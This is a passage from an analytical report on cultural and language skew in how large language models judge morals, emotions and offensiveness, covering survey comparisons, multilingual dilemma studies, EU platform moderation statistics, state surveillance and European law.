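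The correlation was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o, with the lowest, 0.67, for o1-mini. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) had found that English-language models predicted norms across countries worse than they predicted English norms. Mohammadi and colleagues put GPT-3's correlation with the same kind of survey data in that study at about 0.35 to 0.41. The newer results look like great progress, though the methods differed.

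However, a high correlation doesn't require a model to know much about individual countries. Consider two invented countries and a model that gives the first country's answers for both:

| Topic | First country | Second country | Model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Divorce | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Abortion | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The correlation across all six pairs is 0.86. For the second country alone it is 0.95, even though the model's answers on divorce and abortion are 0.6 too permissive. The correlations are high because the model ranks the topics correctly, and people in both countries think bribery is worse than divorce. A model can therefore correlate strongly with world surveys and still make large errors of the kind that Zewail and colleagues found.

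The regional gap also remained. Across all 20 models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, with poor results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. The best models made their largest errors on violence, with an average error of 0.41 on political violence compared with 0.17 on drinking alcohol.

Part of the gap may come from the method. Mohammadi and colleagues asked every question in English and counted "don't know" answers and refusals as 0, the middle of the scale. In a country where many people refuse to discuss homosexuality with an interviewer, this scoring would make the public look more tolerant than it is, and a model that correctly predicted disapproval would score lower.

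### The model's own opinions

Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for its own view, not for an estimate of public opinion, and did not tell it which country they had in mind. The model's own views can differ from its estimates of public opinion. When Mohammadi and colleagues asked it about named countries in English, its estimates correlated at 0.84 with the World Values Survey, yet its own answers in local languages matched public opinion poorly outside the West.

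Vicario and colleagues measured how far GPT-4o-mini shrank the differences between WEIRD and other countries. They calculated a moral distance between each pair of countries from their average answers on each topic, once with the survey data and once with the model's answers. Distances between countries in the same group were mostly slightly larger with the model's answers.

Some of the convergence between the groups comes from the study's design. A country's score is the average of the model's answers in its survey languages, weighted by how many people took the survey in each. Argentina and Guatemala, where everyone took it in Spanish, get identical scores. Answers in English make up 86% of Kenya's score, so it is bound to be close to Britain's, whatever Kenyans think. Someone using the model in English in Nairobi would get the same answers, so users do experience the convergence. But it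 is weak evidence of a Western view of Kenya, since the prompts didn't mention Kenya.

Some of GPT-4o-mini's answers resembled a company's code of conduct more than typical American views or those of any other society. It almost always condemned bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, and did so more severely than the public in most countries, including Western ones.

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, also found that models' moral profiles differed between languages. The study gave a questionnaire on the six moral foundations to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Farsi, English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese, French and Russian. However, a profile that changes with the language isn't necessarily closer to what speakers of that language value, and models' answers to psychological questionnaires can be unreliable.

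Models that are better at a language are not reliably closer to the opinions of its speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models with the World Values Survey in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models came closer to public opinion as their language ability improved, but the results for OpenAI's models and the open OLMo models were inconsistent.

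### The same kind of dilemma in six languages

Survey questions are short and abstract, so some researchers use dilemmas instead. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had to reason in the language of the dilemma and say whether an action was permissible. The current version of the paper includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, so it is one of the few studies in this area with models from 2026.

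On translated American dilemmas, the models matched the human verdicts best in English, as one would expect. On dilemmas from China with verdicts by Chinese annotators, they did best in Russian, with an F1 of 0.51, and English was still slightly ahead of Chinese. The most informative dataset has separate majority verdicts from speakers of each language:

| Language | F1 against that language's own speakers |
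|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these differences, since the speakers of each language supplied their own verdicts. But a score of 0.32 on the Hindi dilemmas looks more like a failure to do the task than like judgment by American standards. If the two possible answers were about equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5, and always giving the same answer would score about 0.33. Qwen3.5 27B's explanations in Hindi were also shorter and used less moral language. An American who read the dilemmas in a good translation would probably agree with Hindi speakers more often than these models did.

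Farid and colleagues then asked whether the models reasoned differently in each language. They had Llama 3.3 70B classify Qwen3.5 27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, was more common. Explanations in Chinese put no special weight on harmony or the group, and appeals to divine command were rare in every language, including Arabic. The researchers conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts but does not adapt its reasoning to the local culture.

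That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one model's explanations and another model's classifications of them. A human expert checked the classifications for only 40 explanations, in English and Hindi. The study also has no explanations written by people for comparison. Arabic speakers justifying a verdict on a neighbour's noisy party might well talk about consequences too, without mentioning God.

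The training data makes the lack of local reasoning more surprising. The researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages that matched phrases in its answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, and for Chinese, Hindi and Russian they mostly came from the corresponding culture. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched the training text exactly, and the figures for the other languages were similarly low. The training data evidently included plenty of local writing, but the model may have learned from it how to phrase an argument without learning which arguments local people find convincing. This is a guess, because matching phrases can't show what caused an answer.

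### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When a model gives a different verdict in Chinese than in English, the cause may be the language of the dilemma or the language the model reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by also testing mixed conditions, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test of moral judgement. Nine models completed all four conditions.

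As an example of the method, the table gives the percentage of Reddit posters whom Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, judged to be in the wrong.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 46.3% | 29.9% |
| Story in Chinese | 46.5% | 38.5% |

Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowered the percentage by 16.4 points for English stories and 8.0 for Chinese ones, an average of 12.2. Switching the story to Chinese changed it by 0.2 points with one reasoning language and 8.6 with the other, an average of 4.4.

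Li and colleagues report average shifts across the nine models of about 7 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story language in both datasets. Averaging the percentages they list for each model gives different results (11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit dilemmas, 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones), but the reasoning language still has the larger effect.

This finding about overall severity doesn't carry over to individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, it reversed clearly more in four of the nine models. Changing the story language made some verdicts harsher and others milder, so the reversals largely cancelled out in the averages. Both languages therefore matter to someone asking about a single quarrel.

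A Reddit poster told her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying with her after losing their home, to stop showering together. When prompted in English, a model judged her to be in the wrong for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. When prompted in Chinese, it judged her to be in the right, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the post suggested that the family was Chinese. The model applied the norms it associated with the language to people who had probably never lived by them, so matching norms to the language of the prompt can also impose a foreign standard.

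Reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient without changing their priorities. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each moral foundation in a dilemma predicted a harsh verdict, and the ranking of the foundations stayed much the same between languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. The models' Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long in characters as their English reasoning. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but if the models also reasoned less before answering, that could explain some of the leniency without any difference in norms.

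The models were generally more lenient than people in both languages. They blamed the poster in 39.6% of the Reddit dilemmas on average, compared with 53.6% for the Reddit users, and in 29.7% of the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 50% in the original annotations. The Reddit users volunteered to judge strangers, so they may be harsher than most Americans. Even so, no single society's morals easily explain the models' leniency towards both sets of posters or GPT-4o-mini's severity about fare dodging.

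### Does a wrong estimate lead to a wrong label?

No published study appears to have tested the premise directly. Such a test would measure a model's errors about the values of several populations, then check whether it makes more labelling errors on texts from the populations it misjudges most. Texts from many countries that local people have labelled for moral concerns are needed for this, but they are scarce. Skórski and Landowska say in *Beyond Human Judgment* that they couldn't examine cultural differences because suitable datasets were not available.

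The dilemma study by Li and colleagues also tests detection indirectly. To analyse the verdicts, they had five LLMs rate how strongly each story involved each of the six foundations, once in English and once in Chinese, and took the median rating for each language. The English and Chinese ratings correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones. When the same five models acted as judges, between 16% and 23% of their verdicts on the Reddit stories changed with the language. Detection seems to have been fairly stable across the two languages and judging less so, although a correlation can't be compared directly with a percentage of changed verdicts, and taking the median hides the inconsistencies of individual models.

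Stable labels can still be wrong in both languages. Two of the researchers, both bilingual, checked the models' labels by rating 20 of the stories in each language, and they deliberately included many hard cases. The models' median was within one point of the human average for 78% to 93% of ratings, depending on the moral foundation, but one point is a quarter of the scale, which ran from −2 to 2. Agreement on purity was weak (kappa 0.24), and in one Chinese case the models gave the highest possible score where the humans gave the lowest. Two raters and 20 stories can't show whether the models' labels lean towards American readers.

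Summarising a story's moral is closer to detection than judging a dilemma is, because it requires finding a moral message in a text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked models and people from different cultures to do this for the same stories. For one Dutch story, GPT-4o gave nearly the same moral in Portuguese and Swedish: justice sometimes requires going outside the usual channels. The Portuguese-speaking reader wrote that taking a life also ends your own, and the Swedish-speaking reader wrote that even a moral police officer can commit a crime for someone they love. All three readings are sensible, and people from the same country could easily differ as much. But the example shows how a model could give less varied morals than readers do without making an obvious mistake.

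In the study of offensiveness ratings in 21 countries, a country's average concern for care or purity had no reliable effect on its ratings. If national values predict so little about how people label comments, a model's mistakes about those values may not affect its labels much. That study was about offence, though, and the link between national values and labels could be stronger for moral concerns.

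There is also a plausible way for the premise to be true. When a post is ambiguous, a reader falls back on what people like the writer usually mean, and a model might do the same. Suppose that 30% of a community's posts are about purity, and that the wording of one post is three times as likely if the writer means purity as if they don't. The odds are then:

0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 3 ≈ 1.29, a probability of about 56%

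A model that underestimates the community's concern, and assumes that only 10% of its posts are about purity, would calculate:

0.1 ÷ 0.9 × 3 ≈ 0.33, a probability of 25%

The reader who knows the community would label the post "purity", and the model would not. If the wording were 50 times as likely, the probabilities would be 96% and 85%, and both would apply the same label. A wrong estimate would therefore matter mostly for ambiguous posts, and only if the model had some indication of who wrote them. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same ambiguous posts with and without the writer's country, and checking whether its labels shift in the direction of its errors about that country.

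## How skewed labels could lead to unequal treatment

A wrong label does no harm until someone acts on it. The argument that skewed labels will lead to unequal treatment therefore has three premises:

- Institutions act on the labels that models give to people's texts.
- The labels contain more errors, or more harmful ones, for some communities than for others.
- Nobody corrects the errors before they take effect.

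If all three are true, institutions will treat some communities worse than others, but not necessarily for their customs and norms. For example, a platform whose software mistakes beach photos for pornography more often in Malta than in Ireland treats the Maltese worse without misreading any Maltese custom. To conclude that people will be treated worse for their customs and norms, we would also need to show that the errors fall on texts whose meaning depends on values, such as the invented post about the daughter who left home, and this step has the least evidence.

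### How much moderation is automatic

Institutions act on labels most visibly in content moderation. In a report that EU law requires, Meta (2025) counted 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, and attributed 81% of them to automation. The share varied greatly with the reason for removal:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Complaints that led to restoration |
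|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

Software made nearly all the moderation decisions on spam and nudity, but only half of those on hate speech and few of those on bullying or threats, where misreading someone's culture would matter most. "Automated" decisions also include those made by programs that find copies of known material or limit how fast an account can post, so language models made only some of them.

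Concern about such models is older than today's LLMs. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Lost in Translation* (2023) examined multilingual models, which learn from dozens or hundreds of languages and apply patterns from English to languages with less text. These models gave companies a cheap way to moderate more languages, but critics warned that they would apply English-language assumptions to other cultures. The center later studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. One of its analysts, Aliya Bhatia, told Fortune (2025) that when a model has no translation for a word, it makes one up, and that many machine-made datasets may therefore contain words no native speaker uses. Developers who test a model on such a dataset could easily miss mistakes that would be obvious to a native speaker.

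No platform appears to have published the share of moderation decisions that LLMs now make. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is beginning to deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement, which may or may not be LLMs. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison write that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review, and that people now mostly measure the quality of those decisions. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but it leaves little doubt that moderation is becoming more automated.

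### Error rates by language

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automatically moderated content that it later restored. The table shows this rate for some languages on Facebook, and the number of reviewers for Facebook and Instagram combined.

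| Language | Overturn rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 111 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 135 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The highest rate was four times the lowest. Italian, Spanish and Dutch had much higher rates than English, while Estonian and Irish had lower ones. Critics of English-centred models would predict a different pattern.

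Moderation can also have a low overturn rate despite many errors. Suppose that software removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, 200 of them wrongly in the first and 300 in the second. If half of the wrongly removed posts in the first language are restored but only a fifth in the second, the overturn rates are 10% and 6%, and the language with more errors looks better moderated. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator, because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

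Agarwal and colleagues show that such records can set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, however few people appeal. A platform that reverses a removal on the original evidence is conceding a mistake. Even if one in ten of the Maltese restorations was a goodwill gesture or had some other cause, at least 22% of the automated decisions were wrong by Facebook's own rules. The same calculation gives at least 9.6% for English. The true English figure could still be higher than the Maltese one, because both are minimums.

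These rates are also weak evidence of misread customs. Of the 786,034 posts that Facebook restored after complaints, including those that people rather than software had removed, only 3% had been removed for hateful conduct, compared with 28% for nudity, so Italian's high rate could come mostly from photographs.

Newer reports contain more figures but are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common template that has fields for precision and recall. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube sorted their figures by country. The paper is inconsistent about whether LinkedIn used languages or countries.

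Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, so its software apparently missed nearly half of the violating posts. Accuracy can still be that high when violations are rare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for advertisements, a gap so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The recall figure for TikTok was 0.938. Social Media Today gives the same number as the share of violating content that TikTok's systems handled without human review. If that share covers only the violations TikTok found, it is not recall, which must also count the violations nobody found.

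Facebook's precision of 0.96 implies that 4% of its automated removals were wrong, yet in the previous half-year it had reversed at least 5.9% in every language. The figures cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of content. But subtracting 4.1%, the overturn rate Meta had given for Facebook and Instagram combined, from 100% also gives about 0.96. If Meta calculated precision that way, it didn't count wrongly removed posts that were never restored as errors. The DSA would apparently allow this because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it doesn't define accuracy. A platform that calculates precision from complaint outcomes can raise its score by granting fewer complaints.

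The best evidence of uneven errors about offence still comes from experiments, such as the one in which GPT-4o matched American judgements of memes better than Indian ones. Platforms' own figures don't show whether a similar gap exists in practice. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compares reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, found that they varied considerably in completeness and usefulness. X's report did not meaningfully link the number of hate-speech reports it received to the number of items it removed. Meta's count of removals for hateful conduct on Facebook combines the whole EU and all targeted groups, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Facebook protects Roma people as well as it protects Catholics. Even if a platform made the same number of errors about two communities, it could still treat them unequally, because the errors could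 remove legitimate posts by one and leave up abuse aimed at the other.

### Corrections that come afterwards

Platforms correct many errors. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms had overturned nearly 50 million moderation decisions under the DSA by February 2026. Correction can also be fast, as the median time for deciding a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours.

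But the post has usually come down by then, and someone has to complain. Facebook received about 21 complaints for every 100 removals for hateful conduct. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* notes that the tendency to appeal varies considerably between people and groups. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their method protects people less if they appeal less. A newcomer who is unsure of the rules may not appeal at all. No platform report discussed here shows which communities are least likely to appeal.

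A user who loses the internal appeal can go to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It took 65 days on average. Users had to fill in its form in one of seven languages, although the disputed post could be in most languages spoken in the EU. In one case, a Romanian user challenged TikTok's suspension of their account for hate speech in March 2025. The centre received the post in May and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok later carried out the centre's decision.

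The centre was able to review the content in fewer than 3,000 cases. In the rest, the user won by default because the platform did not send the content. The centre's rulings are not binding. Meta says Facebook implemented the decisions of such bodies in 32% of disputes in the first half of 2025.

Among the hate-speech cases it could review, the centre disagreed with 45% of 77 removals and with 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up. People choose which disputes to send, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary posts. They do show that failing to remove hatred is a serious part of the problem. A community can suffer both errors if a platform deletes its members' harmless jokes and leaves up posts attacking those members.

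### Monitoring by states

A state that monitors public opinion could wrongly accuse people if its models misclassify what they write in their language. Accurate models also harm these people by making them easier to watch.

*The Party's AI* (2025) describes Chinese efforts to build models that are better at reading minority languages. The report is by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government. The institute found that China's commercial models, including DeepSeek's, are poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because these languages have too few speakers in China to attract companies. Millions of people therefore write posts that censorship systems built on Chinese-language models can't filter.

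The Chinese state is paying to close this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops LLMs in all four languages. Its stated goals include a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would detect topics, follow trends, analyse sentiment and give early warnings. It also aims to analyse posts from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, some of which have Uyghur, Mongolian or Tibetan speakers.

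ASPI calls its evidence partial. The laboratory's website and funding records show what the state wants to build, but not how well the models work or whether the police have acted on a label. But the intention to use sentiment analysis for control is explicit. A mistaken label could be very dangerous in a region where the authorities have arbitrarily detained people on a large scale.

To see how the two harms trade off, suppose that a community writes a million posts, 1,000 of which criticise the government:

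| | Poor model | Good model |
|---|---|---|
| Critical posts found | 300 | 900 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.5% | 47% |

The good model wrongly flags far fewer people but exposes three times as many critics. It also produces a list short and accurate enough for the police to use. A researcher who reduced cultural skew in Uyghur would therefore help some innocent people and endanger others who had also done nothing wrong. AI also makes surveillance easier, according to an ASPI author quoted in Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025), who says it lets the Communist Party watch more people more closely with less effort.

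Muhammad and colleagues, who created the *BRIGHTER* emotion dataset, forbid state actors to use it for high-risk applications, and anyone to use it commercially, without their explicit approval. These restrictions affect only people who use the dataset and respect its terms. A government can pay annotators to label other data, as the Chinese state presumably can for Uyghur.

### Moral appeals aimed at a community

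A model that accurately detects moral concerns would also help anyone who wants to persuade people. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in experiments that political arguments tend to persuade Americans better when they appeal to the audience's own moral values. Conservatives, for example, were more receptive to same-sex marriage when they read that gay couples were loyal and patriotic. A campaign could label a community's posts by moral foundation, find that loyalty and purity come up often, and have an LLM rewrite the campaign's message to appeal to those values.

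Tailoring messages to a group's values isn't always harmful. A health service that learns why families distrust a vaccine and addresses their reasons treats them with more respect than one that sends everyone the same leaflet. Tailoring becomes manipulation when a campaign hides its purpose or exploits a fear. The same labels could help someone persuade a devout community that its neighbours are unclean, or help scammers find which appeals to family duty will work.

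The evidence for the whole chain is thin because none of these studies combined automatic labelling with persuasion. Models are also still worst at detecting some of the moral concerns that a persuasion campaign would most want to find. By one measure, even Claude Sonnet 4 missed more than half of the purity cases. But a campaign needs less accuracy than a court. If it sends a million messages, it can gain something even when its guesses about a community are only slightly better than chance.

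### Research and polling

LLMs can help researchers study neglected languages, but counts of the models' labels may misrepresent the people who speak those languages. Suppose that after a flood, 20% of the posts in each of two languages express fear. A model that detects 80% of the fearful posts in the first language and 40% in the second, with no false alarms, will label 16% of posts in the first and 8% in the second as fearful. An official who allocates help by these counts will send more to the first group, although both are equally afraid.

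There is little evidence that officials already base such decisions on LLM labels. The uneven errors are better documented, for instance in GPT-4 Turbo's sentiment labels for Hausa and Tsonga.

Pollsters face a further danger if they ask a model what people think instead of asking people. In the study of 48 countries, GPT models underestimated the moral concern of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. A development agency relying on such estimates might conclude that a policy would offend nobody and learn otherwise only after introducing it.

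Researchers have time to check their labels before they publish, unlike a platform handling millions of posts an hour. But the people they miscount have no way to object. Platforms usually notify users whose posts they remove, but a Tsonga speaker will never know that a study counted their worried tweet as neutral.

### Emotional support and advice

When someone asks a chatbot for support, the emotion the model detects can affect its answer, and the person may act on that answer without any institution being involved. For example, a father who writes that his daughter has left and that he can't face his neighbours may be ashamed. If the model classifies his message as anger at his daughter, it may advise him to calm down and respect her choice. That could be good advice about his daughter without helping him with his shame.

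Two findings give reason to expect such mistakes. Models chose embarrassment and sadness less often than Japanese annotators did, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental health in Chinese than in English. But the studies examined different outputs, labels in the first and advice in the second, and neither measured whether people felt or fared worse afterwards.

Unlike moderation, conversation lets the user correct the model. The father can reply that he isn't angry, and a good model will adjust. Someone in distress may not do this, especially if they treat the model's reading as expert opinion or don't have a word for what they feel. Muhammad and colleagues warn that systems built on their data may be unreliable for individual texts, and that nobody should use them for critical decisions about a person, for example in health care, without expert supervision. This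 is sensible for any emotion label, since even people from the writer's own country are guessing what the writer feels.

Adapting too much to a culture is also a risk. A chatbot that responds to every Indian father as if he cares about family honour would serve a father badly if he is secretly proud of his daughter. His daughter may use the same chatbot, and if it learns to defer to the presumed norms of her community, it could advise her to go home.

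### Biased moderators and cruder tools

Human moderators also apply their own norms, and many communities have hardly any moderators. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the moderator numbers in 2023 and 2024 DSA reports with the amount of content in each language. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly every official EU language, while X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had major gaps. According to The Media Leader, 16 million people in the EU used X with no moderator for their national language, and Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic consistently had proportionally fewer moderators than English across platforms.

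For these users, the alternative to an LLM is often a word list, a stranger reading a translation, or no moderation at all. A word list would delete a friendly "you jammy bastard" and leave up a veiled threat. An LLM that understands most of a language would probably be an improvement, even if it understands English better.

A new model can improve in every language and still widen the gap between them. If it cuts the error rate from 30% to 10% in one language and from 40% to 30% in another, both communities are better off, but the difference between their error rates doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. The second community can fairly complain about how the company spent its money, but it doesn't have a good reason to want the old model back.

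Human and machine bias also differ in their effects. Moderators with different backgrounds make different mistakes, so one may misunderstand and remove a proverb that another would leave up. A single model is likely to make the same mistake every time the proverb appears, on every platform that uses the model. But its developers can test the model on thousands of examples of that proverb in an afternoon and change it, which is harder to do with a thousand moderators.

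That advantage depends on someone noticing the mistake. Meta says it also now uses AI to help measure how much violating content is on its platforms. If the systems that judge posts and those that measure violations misread a custom in the same way, the reports will look good despite the errors. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such shared errors can also make a platform's appeal process miss valid complaints.

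The case for a better tool is much weaker when the state uses it. A Uyghur who wants to criticise the government, for example, would be best off if the censors had no tool at all.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that detects anger or shame in the words of a post falls outside this definition. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give sentiment analysis of written text as an example of something the Act's ban doesn't cover.

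The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education took effect on 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A call centre may not use software to detect irritation in an employee's voice, but this rule does not stop it from running a transcript of the same call through an LLM. In other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

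Systems that analyse written text can come under the high-risk rules for other reasons. An LLM that ranks job applicants by the warmth of their letters would be high-risk because it helps decide whom to hire. The Act also lists some uses by police and migration authorities as high-risk. It exempts systems used only for national security, and it can't prevent a government outside the EU from monitoring its own citizens.

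EU rules on political advertising are more relevant to moral appeals. Since October 2025, they have banned advertisers from targeting people online using profiles based on sensitive data, such as religious beliefs, political opinions or ethnic origin. The rules do not mention moral foundations, so it is unclear whether a high "purity" score would count as data about someone's religion.

The DSA gives users of any language the right to an explanation when a platform removes their post and the right to complain about the removal. Platforms may not leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. However, the accuracy figures they must publish cover only the EU's 24 official languages, so they do not have to report how well their software handles Arabic, Turkish or Romani, which many people in the EU speak. If a Roma woman posts in Hungarian, her posts are counted only as part of the average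 for Hungarian.

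## Ways to reduce cultural skew, and their limits

Developers and researchers can reduce cultural skew in a model's labels by changing the instructions, the model or the reference labels. Instructions are the easiest to change because anyone can rewrite a prompt, while new reference labels require finding and paying the right people. Most tests of new instructions have measured their effect on survey answers or advice, not on labels for emotion, offence or moral concerns.

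### Telling the model whose view to take

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested "cultural prompting", which means telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country. They used people's answers to ten questions from international values surveys to place 107 countries and territories on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. They then placed five OpenAI models on the same map, the newest being GPT-4o from May 2024. They first prompted each model without a nationality, then told it to answer as an average person born and living in each country.

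Naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to the real answers for 71% of countries, GPT-4 for 78% and GPT-4 Turbo for 81%. The table shows how far GPT-4o was from some of these countries on the map.

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

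When the prompt gave no nationality, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as Finns do. When told to be Finnish, it gave answers that were much less like theirs. For Taiwan, the default answers were already a poor match, and the nationality prompt made the match worse.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name reduced the average distance between the answers and the survey for all five. They also had a program repeatedly rewrite the instruction and keep the versions that brought the answers closest to the survey. On countries the program had not used, its best set-up beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models, although some countries still got worse results. *Personalization,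 Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that country prompts captured broad contrasts, such as those between India or China and English-speaking countries. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prompts changed the answers substantially but often with little benefit.

Results also depend on how researchers question a model. In the study by Eren and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B came closest to the survey with the handwritten prompt. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the probability that the same model assigned to sentences saying that a behaviour is right or wrong in a given country. By this method, the model's moral judgments had almost no correlation with the World Values Survey (0.04).

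*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant test for labelling. It used the English posts that people in five countries had labelled for hate speech, and began each prompt with "The following statement was made in" and a country's name. FlanT5-XXL, an older open model, then agreed better with the annotators from every country. GPT-3.5 still agreed less with South Africans and Singaporeans than with Americans, Britons and Australians. Telling the models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone of a certain ethnicity, gave inconsistent results. The earlier tests on these posts and on the translated memes found no benefit from naming a country, so the evidence that it improves labelling is mixed.

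*Hate Personified* also gave the writer's location in its prompt, although the labels depended on the reader's location. The researchers presented the same post as coming from each of the five countries, so the stated location was usually false. A true location could be more useful. Given that a post comes from Cape Town, a model can interpret "Coloured" as the ordinary name of a South African community. In London, the word would be a dated and offensive term for Black people.

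### Supplying background

Naming the country doesn't help if the model lacks the local knowledge needed to understand a post. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to fill such gaps for Korean comments. GPT-4o picks out the phrases that need explaining, searches the web and writes a factual note about them, without labelling the comment as offensive or not. In a preliminary study, students from Indonesia and Germany had wrongly marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. A note could have explained that these collaborators were Koreans who served Japan's colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn.

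On 12 comments, the notes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.92 and that of three non-Korean people from 0.22 to 0.61. Together, the three people went from 8 right answers out of 36 to 22. Their improvement may be overstated, because they judged the same comments twice and had the notes only the second time. They could apparently answer "I don't know", which would explain why they first scored so far below chance.

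The researchers then tested a full moderation system on 171 comments. Three copies of GPT-4o judged each comment using the notes, and if they disagreed, three non-Korean students decided by majority vote. The system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, and the students judged only 28 comments. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on comments about internet culture and from 69% to 78% on those that depended on Korean attitudes, but fell from 78% to 75% on those that required factual knowledge about Korea.

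Many of the remaining errors were on comments that the Korean annotators themselves disagreed about. When the three copies of GPT-4o agreed, they were wrong on 13% of the comments that the annotators had labelled unanimously, but on 45% of those the annotators had disagreed on. More background is unlikely to settle how to label such comments, since the annotators presumably had it already.

Background information can also be false. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice in 9,261 everyday situations across 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The right answer, according to an online guide to cultures, is to open it later. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the guide.

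| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
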